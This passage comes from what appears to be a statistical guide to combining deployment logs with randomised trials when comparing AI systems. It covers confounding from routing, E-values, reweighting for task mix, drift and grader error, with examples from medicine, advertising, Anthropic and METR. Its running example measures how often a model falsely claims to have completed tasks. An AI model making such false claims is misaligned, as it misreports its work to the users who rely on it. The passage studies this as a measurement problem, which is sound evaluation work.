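Some recent clinical methods make this kind of adjustment before borrowing outside data. In *Augmenting Treatment Arms With External Data Through Propensity-Score Weighted Power Priors*, Polak, Labrecque and colleagues (2025) use propensity weights to reduce measured confounding, then apply a modified power prior to protect against unmeasured confounding. Their outside data come from expanded access, which lets seriously ill patients take a drug outside its trial, much as some customers get early access to a model.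 The method never gives an outside patient more weight than a trial patient. In simulations, it compared favourably with existing methods on precision and false positives.

*Improving operating characteristics of clinical trials by augmenting control arm* (2026) combines propensity weights with a power prior that discounts different components of the outside data separately. The ordinary power prior applies one discount to a whole dataset, which the paper argues is a poor fit when some of the data are more relevant than the rest. The same objection applies to using one discount for a log that has detailed records for some conversations and almost none for others.

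These two methods add outside patients to a single arm, so their propensity score is the probability that a patient is in the trial, whereas e(x) is the probability of getting one system rather than the other. A company that borrows the whole difference between systems has to account for both kinds of selection.

### Hidden confounding in a large log

Suppose the log doesn't record task types and the company uses the difference as prior information anyway. Collecting more data would make the result more misleading. With five million conversations from each system, the standard error would fall from 0.07 to 0.007 points, but the estimated difference would still be 1.0.

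A power prior doesn't remove the bias either. With a0 = 0.02, which borrows 1,000 conversations from each log, the estimated difference rises from the trial's 0.6 points to 0.81, and from 1.1 standard deviations to 2.2. This discount seems cautious, but it makes an inconclusive trial look like evidence against B. If the trial had found 12 failures from each system, the estimate would still be 0.48 points, about half of the bias in the logs.

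Dynamic borrowing helps only if the trial's result clearly differs from the logged one. In the example, the trial's difference is within one standard error of the logged difference, so it gives no sign that the logged difference is biased. Across repeated trials of identical systems, with 1,000 conversations in each arm, a test at the 5% level would detect a bias of 1.0 points only about half the time.

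In Asiaee and Pal's model, the company could centre the prior for the comparative bias on, say, 0.5 points. It would need to get that figure from another source, such as a sample of conversations in which people had read and classified the tasks.

### The E-value

How strong would a hidden confounder have to be to produce the whole logged difference? The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, answers this for a risk ratio RR above 1:

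E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The ratio of the logged failure rates is 1.8/0.8 = 2.25, which gives an E-value of 3.9. A hidden characteristic could explain away the difference if it were 3.9 times as common in B's conversations as in A's and also made failure 3.9 times as likely. If one of these ratios were lower, the other would have to be higher. For instance, a characteristic that tripled the failure rate would have to be six times as common in B's conversations.

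The formula comes from a limit on how much bias a confounder can cause. If the confounder is r times as common with B and multiplies the failure rate by s, it can inflate the risk ratio by at most

r × s / (r + s − 1)

In the example, agentic tasks are 6 times as common with B and fail 4.3 times as often as other tasks. The limit is therefore about 2.8, which is more than enough to produce the observed ratio of 2.25.

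An E-value of 3.9 may be fairly reassuring in medicine, where few unmeasured traits are so strongly related to both a treatment and a disease, but it should not be reassuring for logs from a system with a router. Engineers build routers to separate hard tasks from easy ones, so r can be very large, and the maximum bias then approaches s, the ratio between the failure rates of hard and easy tasks. The E-value is more useful when compared with the strength of a confounder that the company can measure. If long tasks are known to fail four times as often as short ones, a hidden factor of similar strength is plausible.

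Confounding can explain smaller differences even more easily. The trial's ratio of 1.5 would have an E-value of only 2.4 if it came from a log. Analysts often also report the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no difference. For the logged ratio, this value is 3.4, and a longer log could raise it to at most 3.9.

### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

In research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, a large difference in the logs did not appear in a trial. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 automated classifiers to detect emotional content, such as signs of loneliness, requests for support or the use of pet names. They first ran these on 398,707 conversations from late 2024. Most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations.

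In their main log analysis, which covered more than three million conversations, Phang and colleagues compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with its heaviest users, meaning anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 by voice messages on some day. (The joint announcement, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), refers to nearly 40 million interactions, but the paper's comparable figure, about 36 million, counts classifications, and each conversation received several.) The heavy users' conversations had more emotional content on every classifier. Most heavy users showed very little of it, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations.

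A survey drew 4,076 responses from the two groups. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though this was a minority view in both groups. The survey had its own selection problem, since it included only people who chose to answer a pop-up.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of daily conversation (personal, non-personal or on any subject they liked). Because so many people dropped out, the groups that finished may differ in ways that random assignment would otherwise have prevented. The nine groups did end up similar in size, with at least 99 people in each.

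When participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, voice did not clearly lead to more emotional conversations. The assistant's messages contained more emotional cues in text than in either voice condition. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional engagement choose voice, which would explain the pattern in the logs. An evaluator who had used the logs as a prior for the effect of voice would have expected voice to multiply emotional cues by three to ten.

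Self-selection may not account for the whole gap. Nearly 70% of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and those in the voice groups could still type. Phang and colleagues also expect assigned tasks and voices to dampen emotional use. But a dampened effect should still favour voice, and the results for the assistant's messages favoured text.

Participants in the trial chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond a daily minimum, and the heaviest users became more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less with other people. Because usage was not randomised, this link is observational, even though the data come from a randomised trial. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (correlation −0.09). The correlation between usage time and the change in socialising was −0.22. Heavy use may reduce contact with others, or something else, such as a bad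 month, may cause both. OpenAI describes the link between extended use and worse outcomes as correlational, not causal.

Usage time also complicates the comparison between voice and text. Phang and colleagues report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for usage time. But usage was recorded after people were assigned to a condition, and the assignment may have affected it. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set task. When the comparison is limited to people with equal usage, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the team's separate report on the trial, is more cautious. Its October 2025 version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but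 heavier voluntary use was associated with worse outcomes.

Measuring the effect of heavy use would require a trial that assigns how much each person uses a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomized only whether each of 183 people used a companion chatbot. Their design can show the effect of being given a chatbot, but not the effect of the heavy use that some people choose.

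### Adjusted and randomised estimates compared

Medicine has the best evidence on how well adjustment works. The RCT-DUPLICATE programme tried to reproduce 32 randomised drug trials using US health insurance claims (Wang and Schneeweiss, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). The team chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders were visible in the claims data. For each trial, it registered a protocol before analysing the outcomes, applied the trial's entry rules and matched patients on a propensity score, aiming to balance more than 100 characteristics.

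The correlation between the trials' results and the adjusted estimates was 0.82. About two thirds of the adjusted estimates (66%) fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. In a post hoc split, the correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. Two trials were still running when the team made its estimates. In both cases the later result was close to the estimate: hazard ratios of 0.98 against a predicted 0.91, and 1.28 against 1.35. (A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event, such as a heart attack, occurs in two groups, and 1 means no difference.)

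These five pairs illustrate the range of results.

| Trial | Randomised hazard ratio | Claims data, unadjusted | Claims data, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| ONTARGET (blood pressure) | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT (lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

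For LEADER, the adjustment removed nearly all of a large bias. For PARADIGM-HF, it moved the estimate further from the trial's result. For IMPACT, the adjusted estimate indicated harm while the trial's estimate indicated benefit, and neither confidence interval included 1.

Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, examined why 29 of the pairs disagreed. The disagreements were 1.9 times as large as sampling error would produce. Accounting for three design differences reduced this figure to 1.0: treatment that began in hospital, where claims data miss it; trials that made participants stop certain existing drugs; and slow-acting drugs, which patients in ordinary care often stop taking too soon. This suggests that leftover confounding was not the main cause of the disagreements. But the researchers chose those three differences from ten candidates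 after fitting 1,024 models to only 29 pairs, and they call the analysis exploratory.

The usual random-effects formula, applied to those 29 pairs of published estimates, also gives a rough value for tau, the spread in a commensurate prior, of about 0.15 in the log hazard ratio. Apart from sampling error, 95% of adjusted estimates would then lie within a factor of about 1.35 of the randomised result. In the example with A and B, unrecorded routing inflated the risk ratio by a factor of 2.25, far outside that range.

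Agreement is weaker across a wider selection of studies. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of observational and randomised estimates from 49 studies. They found a correlation of 0.58, or 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the observational study most closely imitated the trial. On average, the observational estimates were 0.97 times the randomised ones, but 17% of the pairs differed by a factor of more than about 1.4. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol, so selective reporting may have made the agreement look stronger than it is. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an analysis of 29 reviews, likewise found a median ratio of 0.92 but differences it classed as extreme in 43.2% of cases. An evaluator with one log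 needs to know how far a single estimate may be off, and a small average bias does not show that.

Online advertising is a closer parallel to a routed AI product, because software decides who sees what. In work presented in 2016, Gordon and Zettelmeyer compared observational methods with 15 randomised experiments at Facebook, each with between 2 million and 150 million users. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, extended the comparison to 663 experiments. They had more than 5,000 recorded features of each user, and tried to recover the experimental results without relying on random assignment. They applied propensity score matching within strata and double machine learning, which uses flexible models to predict both who sees an ad and how people behave.

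The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which an ad increased an outcome. The outcomes run from early signs of interest (upper funnel) to final actions such as purchases (lower funnel).

| Outcome | Randomised experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper funnel | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle funnel | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Lower funnel | 5% | 24% | 64% |

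In the 2022 working paper, even the better method overstated the median lift about threefold for upper- and middle-funnel outcomes and almost fivefold for lower-funnel outcomes. Gordon and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2023, where the median error for lower-funnel outcomes was 62 percentage points, compared with a median lift of 6%.

Much of the contrast with medicine probably comes from how the selection works. RCT-DUPLICATE chose questions for which the main confounders were recorded, and doctors often choose between similar drugs for reasons unrelated to the patient's prospects. An advertising platform targets people who are likely to respond, so its choices depend on a prediction of the outcome itself, much like those of a router that sends difficult tasks to B.

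Gordon and colleagues conclude that observational methods may not work for advertising until platforms log the features specific to each ad auction. A company with its own router can do the equivalent by saving the router's inputs and the probability of each choice with every request. The propensity score is then known and doesn't have to be estimated. When users choose from a menu, no such record exists. If the company sets tau to 1 point for the difference between A and B, to allow for a bias of about a point in either direction, the logs get less than a quarter of the weight and the trial gets the rest.

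## Differences in users, tasks and time

A system's failure rate also depends on who its users are and what they ask for. The rate in the log can therefore be wrong for the trial even if everyone in the product uses A, so that nobody chose between systems.

### How task mix can explain the whole gap

Suppose, as in the routing example, that A fails on 0.6% of ordinary tasks and 2.6% of agentic ones, in the product and in the trial alike. Agentic tasks make up 10% of the log. They make up 30% of the trial, because its designers wanted plenty of long tasks. The overall rates are then

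- log: 0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 2.6% = 0.8%
- trial: 0.7 × 0.6% + 0.3 × 2.6% = 1.2%

The task mix accounts for the running example's entire gap of 0.4 percentage points. The gap equals the difference in the share of agentic tasks (20 points) multiplied by the difference between the failure rates on agentic and other tasks (2.0 points). A difference in mix matters only if the failure rates also differ. For example, if the trial had a larger share of French speakers than the log, but A failed equally often in French and English, the company could ignore the difference in language.

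A small a0 or a large tau would only give an estimate between the two rates, even though the log contains all the information needed to calculate 1.2%.

### Reweighting the log

Let p_L(x) be the share of the log's conversations with tasks of type x, and p_T(x) the share in the trial. Reweighting gives each logged conversation the weight

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_L(x)

Each ordinary conversation gets a weight of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, and each agentic one gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3. The log's 270 failures in ordinary conversations then count as 210, and its 130 failures in agentic conversations count as 390. The total is 600 weighted failures in 50,000 weighted conversations, or 1.2%.

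When there are many recorded characteristics, the analyst can instead fit a model that predicts whether a conversation with characteristics x comes from the trial (S = 1) or the log (S = 0). The analyst then weights each logged conversation in proportion to P(S = 1 | x) / P(S = 0 | x).

The table shows what reweighting does to the comparison with B, using the normal approximation and a commensurate prior.

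| Use of the log | tau | A's estimated rate | B minus A | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.20% | 0.60 points | 1.1 |
| As recorded | 0.2 points | 0.90% | 0.90 points | 2.0 |
| As recorded | 0 | 0.81% | 0.99 points | 2.4 |
| Reweighted | 0.2 points | 1.20% | 0.60 points | 1.3 |
| Reweighted | 0 | 1.20% | 0.60 points | 1.4 |

Borrowing heavily from the log as recorded made B look clearly worse than A. After reweighting, the difference is 1.4 standard deviations even with full pooling, so the apparent evidence against B came from the log's easier tasks.

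Unequal weights cost some precision. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

which gives about 34,600 of the original 50,000. This is too generous, because it assumes that every conversation is equally variable, whereas the heavily weighted agentic conversations vary the most. The standard error of the reweighted rate is 0.07 points, compared with 0.04 before. A random sample of about 22,800 conversations with the trial's mix would be equally precise.

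That loss hardly matters for a trial with 1,000 conversations per arm, but it matters a great deal when the log has few of the tasks that are common in the trial. If only 100 of the 50,000 logged conversations were agentic, each of those 100 would get a weight of 150, and the effective sample size would drop to about 1,100. The standard error would then be about 0.48 points, larger than the 0.34 from A's own arm of the trial.

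### What reweighting requires

Every type of task in the trial has to appear in the log. Suppose a tenth of the trial's tasks involved attached files and the log excluded all such conversations. If A fails on 1% of those tasks, they add 0.1 percentage points to its overall failure rate in the trial, and if it fails on 10%, they add a full percentage point. The log can't narrow this range. The company can use the log as prior information for the other nine tenths of the tasks and rely on the trial alone for those with attached files.

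A's failure rate within each type also has to be the same in both sources. The trial provides only a rough check of this. If its 12 failures were 4 in 700 ordinary tasks and 8 in 300 agentic ones, the 95% interval for the agentic rate would be about 1.2% to 5.2%. An error of one percentage point in that rate would shift the reweighted total by 0.3 points, so tau is still needed after reweighting. It now has to cover only the differences that remain within each type of task, so the company can justify a smaller value than it could for the raw log.

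Almost any label that a classifier can apply to a million conversations is broad, including "agentic". Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, part of a series on how people use its Claude models, compares the same kinds of output across products (Anthropic, 2026). A conversation that produces a blog post or article takes a median of 13 rounds in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, while the median Claude Code session has one human prompt. The requests are similar, but chat and Cowork users typically correct the draft about a dozen times, and Claude Code users typically accept the first result. A failure rate from one product might therefore not hold in the other, even for blog posts alone.

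Finally, the company has to decide which population it wants to estimate the difference for. The estimand in the running example is the difference for the trial's users and tasks, but a release committee may care more about the product's actual users, with their 10% of agentic tasks. In that case, the company needs to reweight the trial results to match the mix in the log. Suppose 6 of B's 18 failures were on ordinary tasks and 12 were on agentic tasks, so that B fails 1.5 times as often as A on both types. With the product's mix, A's failure rate in the trial becomes 0.78% and B's becomes 1.17%. The difference shrinks from 0.60 to 0.39 percentage points, although neither system has changed. The log can be useful here even when nobody trusts its failure labels, because it is the best available record of what people ask for.

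### A horizon of 2 hours or 19

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how far estimates from logs can differ from those based on a fixed set of tasks. It uses logs to estimate Claude's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which Claude's success rate falls to 50%. METR also estimates time horizons, but from a benchmark of software tasks that it assigns to every model. METR's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 2 hours.

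| Source | Who chose the tasks | What counts as one attempt | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task suite | METR | The model works autonomously | About 2 hours |
| API logs | Businesses and developers | One request and one response | 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai logs | Mostly consumers | A whole conversation | About 19 hours (extrapolated) |

The logs consisted of a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records, all from one week in November 2025. Most of the usage was of Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's (2026) summary of the report. The figures are useful for comparing methods but are weak evidence of what current models can do.

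For each transcript, Claude judged whether it had completed the task and estimated how long a person would have needed without AI. Appel and colleagues grouped the transcripts by occupational task, using the US government's O*NET database, and plotted each task's success rate against its estimated length. They then fitted a straight line and found the task length at which it crossed 50% success. They checked the Claude.ai ratings against a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts in which users had given feedback, and checked the API ratings using internal and synthetic data. They claim only that the ratings are directionally accurate.

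In the API data, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks over five hours, so the line crosses 50% within the range of the data. In Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and the 19-hour horizon comes from extending the line beyond the data. Claude.ai conversations had an average estimated length of 3.1 hours and a success rate of 67%. If the line passes near that point, it drops by only about one percentage point per hour, so a grader that overstates success by five points would add about five hours to the horizon.

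Anthropic offers two explanations for the difference from METR's result. The first is that users in a conversation can break a complex task into smaller steps and correct Claude after each one. The 19 hours would then reflect the combined ability of Claude and its user. The second is that users bring tasks they expect Claude to do successfully. Appel and colleagues add that users weigh the effort of setting up a problem against the time they would save. If people avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the logged success rate overstates how often Claude would succeed across the full range of tasks.

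Reweighting by task length would not reconcile these numbers. The horizon already compares success at a given length, and the results still differ by a factor of more than nine. The two logs alone differ by a factor of five. So either tasks that would take a person three hours differ in kind between Claude.ai, the API and METR's suite, or the working conditions differ too much for one success rate to apply. Reweighting by other recorded characteristics, such as the type of task, might help. Computer and mathematical tasks make up 52% of the API sample and 36% of the Claude.ai sample. But logs don't record the tasks that users considered and decided not to try.

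An evaluator who centered a prior for METR's measurement on the Claude.ai figure would have needed to make it very wide. For METR's 2 hours to fall within two standard deviations of Claude.ai's 19 hours, one standard deviation would have to be about a factor of three. The more precise API figure would have been a much better basis for the prior, but that was hard to know in advance.

Selection can also hide progress. Appel and colleagues warn that a better model might show no improvement in their data, because users may respond by giving it harder versions of the same tasks. A company's new model B could then be better than model A at everything and still have the same failure rate in the logs.

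### Selection in METR's developer trials

Self-selection affects trials as well as deployment logs, because people choose whether to join a trial and sometimes what to work on once they are in it.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. It included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial.

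| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Because of selection, METR doesn't trust its own estimates, in which the tools went from slowing the original developers down to speeding them up, while the new recruits gained little. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, which made it harder to recruit and keep them. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection worse.

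Random assignment can't correct for this, because it happens after the developer has submitted the task. Suppose all of a developer's tasks would take equally long by hand, and AI cuts the time by 10% on four fifths of them and by 60% on the rest. The average saving is 20%. If the developer submits only the first kind, METR will estimate a saving of 10%. That estimate is correct for the submitted tasks, but most people would want one that covers the other tasks too.

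After assignment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The tasks completed with and without AI may therefore differ in difficulty, which could bias the comparison even for the tasks that developers submitted. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

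METR says the data are an unreliable signal of the current effect of AI tools. It thinks its estimate is likely a lower bound and that AI tools probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much the speedup grew.

The data also allow a rough estimate of how much the missing tasks could matter. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample. The estimate was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer who gained the most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which gave an overall speed-up of about 20%. TFD chose these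 values to lean high and warns that they can't truly correct for the selection. The calculation assumes that the missing tasks resemble some of the submitted ones, but the developers' own accounts suggest that they withheld tasks because those tasks were different.

Fixed tasks solve part of the problem. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not withhold tasks, and none had to work without AI, which should make recruitment easier. But the result covers only one task, and a company interested in the full range of its users' work would still need the log to find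 out how typical that task is.

### When two selected sources agree

Suppose a log and a trial do give the same rate, after reweighting. If θ is the rate that the company really wants to know, and b_T and b_L are the selection biases of the trial and the log, the observed gap is

(θ + b_T) − (θ + b_L) = b_T − b_L

apart from chance. A gap of zero therefore shows only that the two biases are about equal. They could both be zero, but they could also both be large.

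In the running example, people may have learned that A can't handle spreadsheets with macros and stopped asking it to, both in the product and in the trial. If these tasks are a tenth of what customers would like to delegate, and A would falsely claim to have completed 10% of them, its failure rate over everything customers would like to delegate is 0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 2.1%. The reweighted log and the trial both give 1.2%. Dynamic borrowing makes the problem worse because it borrows more when the two sources agree. With the robust mixture prior, the weight on borrowing would rise from 0.50 to about 0.72, and the company would get a narrow interval around 1.2% when the actual rate is about 2.1%.

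The 1.2% figure is correct for the trial's own tasks, but applying it to customers is a mistake because they may start handing over macros once they read about promised improvements in B's release notes.

Productivity estimates show the same pattern. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of 3 times, which is within the range of 1.5 to 13 times from METR's study of its staff's transcripts. The overlap does little to confirm either figure, because both depend heavily on which tasks people choose to do with AI, and people tend to choose tasks where it saves a lot of time. The survey also had a response rate of around 2% among people METR emailed, and in the early-2025 trial developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. METR expects speed-ups to overstate the gain in value, because people take on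 extra, less important tasks that AI makes quick. Survey respondents put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

Two sources with opposite biases can be more informative than two that agree. METR believes that its late-2025 trial understates the gain from AI, and it treats its transcript estimates as a soft upper bound. If both had covered the same people in the same period, the true gain would probably lie between them. But the trial covers open-source developers and the transcripts cover METR's own staff, and the range from a few per cent to 13 times is too wide to be much use. A company can still apply the same reasoning to its own sources if it records why each is selected and whether that probably raises or lowers the estimate.

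### Drift

The users and tasks in a log also change over time. If a new feature doubles the share of agentic tasks in the running example from 10% to 20%, A's failure rate rises from 0.8% to 1.0% even though the model hasn't changed. A weekly plot of the overall rate would show only the rise, but separate plots for each task type would be flat.

Claude's logs changed by similar amounts within three months. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some students were on winter break, and many new sign-ups brought in more casual users. Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code splits work into many smaller calls that Anthropic's classifier labels as separate tasks. A project that appears as one conversation in an old log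 can therefore appear as dozens of records in a new one.

Usage also varies over shorter periods. Earlier editions of the index used seven-day samples, but when Anthropic began sampling continuously, it found that personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A company whose trial runs in office hours should compare it with logged conversations from office hours. A log from a single week may also be skewed by an event the analyst has forgotten.

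Users also learn what works. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, again by Claude's own rating. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 after further adjustment for the model, the type of use and the country. So the second condition for reweighting can fail even with very detailed task labels, because success on the same task depends on the user.

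Anthropic considers it possible that people get better at using Claude through practice. But early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with, and people for whom Claude worked badly may have left, so they no longer appear in the log. Whatever the cause, if most of the trial's participants are new to the product, the analyst should add time since sign-up to the recorded characteristics and give more weight to logged conversations with new users. The cause does matter for predicting future failure rates. If people improve with practice, the failure rate among new users should fall over the following months. If dissatisfied users leave, the rate among those who stay will fall without anyone having improved.

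The simplest protection against drift is to use only recent conversations, but this leaves fewer conversations for reweighting. The latest tenth of the company's log would have 5,000 conversations, of which about 500 would be agentic. After reweighting to the trial's mix, the standard error would be about 0.23 points, compared with 0.07 for the full log. The smaller log would still be as informative as about 2,300 trial conversations, more than twice the number in A's arm. If the company also wanted to match on sign-up date, language and time of day, it would soon run out of agentic conversations and would have to decide which of these differences affect the failure rate.

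## Differences in what counts as the outcome

A log can cover the right users, tasks and period and still give the wrong rate if the log and the trial count different events under the same name. The table shows how this could happen with false claims of completion.

| Difference | What the trial counts | What the log counts |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Failures found by people who open the edited files | Failures found by a model that reads the transcript |
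| Unit | Conversations with at least one false claim | Single responses with a false claim |
| Observation window | Failures that come to light within a week | Failures visible by the last message |
| Proxy | False claims | Complaints from users |

The choice of unit can change a rate severalfold. Suppose the 50,000 logged conversations contain 250,000 responses, and each of the 400 failed conversations contains one false claim. The failure rate is then 0.8% per conversation but 0.16% per response. A rate per user is harder to work out because it depends on how the failures cluster. If 10,000 users had five conversations each and the failures were spread at random, about 3.9% of users would meet at least one. If all 400 failures fell on 100 users who kept asking for something A can't do, only 1% of users would.

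The observation window is easy to overlook because a log looks complete once the conversation has ended. If a third of A's false claims can't be detected until the user opens the file the next day, a grader that reads only the transcript can catch at most two thirds of them. In METR's study of Claude Code transcripts, the model grader graded each transcript separately, so it missed cases where a user undid the work in a later session or started a new session to retry a failed task. Linking each user's sessions would help catch both.

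### Counts without exposure

Counts of complaints and incident reports also don't show which system draws them more often unless the company knows how many conversations each system handled. Suppose the company has received 30 complaints about A and 10 about B. If A handled 300,000 conversations and B handled 50,000, B's complaint rate is twice A's. Even this rate depends on how often users notice a failure and bother to report it.

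Self-driving cars are a real example, which *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) examines in detail. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, but the reporting system doesn't adjust for miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road tends to have more crashes on record. Several reports can also describe the same crash. California's reports on test driving did include mileage and the number of disengagements (occasions when the automated system handed over control or the test driver took it). Those figures give a disengagement rate, but companies tested different vehicles on different roads, so a lower rate didn't necessarily mean a safer car.

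The denominator should also be limited to conversations where the outcome could occur. A can't falsely claim to have finished a task if it wasn't given one. If half of the logged conversations contain no task, A's failure rate of 0.8% across all conversations becomes 1.6% across those with a task.

Pinterest has a thorough system for measuring exposure, although it tracks posts that break its content rules, not the behaviour of an AI assistant. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content:

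prevalence = Σ C_j·Y_j / Σ C_j

where C_j is the number of times people viewed item j that day, and Y_j is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. A violating post that a million people see therefore counts far more than one that hardly anyone sees.

Each day the system samples items with a probability that rises with their views and a model's risk score. A language model labels the sample, and the system reweights each item to correct for the uneven sampling. In production, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. The resulting prevalence estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues point out that many harms go unreported, partly because some users don't report content they were looking for. They keep the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't use them as prior information.

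### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the log and the trial differ only in their graders, the company can correct the logged rate. It needs two numbers. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real failures that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of conversations without a failure that the grader leaves unflagged. Let θ be the true failure rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The grader flags real failures at a rate of Se·θ and raises false alarms at a rate of (1 − Sp)(1 − θ), so the rate in the log is

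p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. It assumes that the grader does better than chance, which means Se + Sp is greater than 1.

Suppose the tasks in the log and the trial match, and the log's grader catches two thirds of failures and raises no false alarms. If A's true failure rate is 1.2%, the log contains 600 failures and the grader flags 400 of them, which gives the same 0.8% as before. Dividing 0.8% by two thirds recovers the true rate. With the power prior and no discount, the estimated difference between B and A falls from 1.09 percentage points (2.5 standard deviations) with the uncorrected log to about 0.70 points (1.6 standard deviations) with the corrected log.

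Lowering the grader's specificity from 100% to 99.8% changes the result a great deal. The grader would then raise about 99 false alarms in the log, a quarter of all its flags. The corrected failure rate drops to 0.6/0.665 = 0.90%, and the fully pooled difference goes back up to about 1.0 points, or 2.3 standard deviations. The table shows the corrected rate for other graders that would also have flagged 0.8% of the log.

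| Specificity | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 67% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.60% | 1.20% | 1.00% |
| 99.8% | 1.20% | 0.90% | 0.75% |
| 99.5% | 0.61% | 0.45% | 0.38% |
| 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the grader would raise enough false alarms to produce every flag in the log, even if A never failed.

Missed failures reduce the measured rate by a fixed proportion, while false alarms add a nearly fixed amount, so false alarms matter more the rarer the harm is. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a violation that makes up 0.1% of views. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest therefore writes its grading prompts to keep false alarms low while maintaining a minimum sensitivity. It normally reports the uncorrected rate, but as a rule of thumb it applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches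 about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% is a quarter of the measured 0.8%, which is above that threshold.

### Uncertainty about the grader

So far the sensitivity and specificity have been known exactly, but in practice the company has to estimate them by comparing the log's grader with the trial's graders on the same conversations. Write f for the false-alarm rate, 1 − Sp. Dobi and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

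Var(θ) ≈ [Var(p) + θ²·Var(Se) + (1 − θ)²·Var(f)] / (Se − f)²

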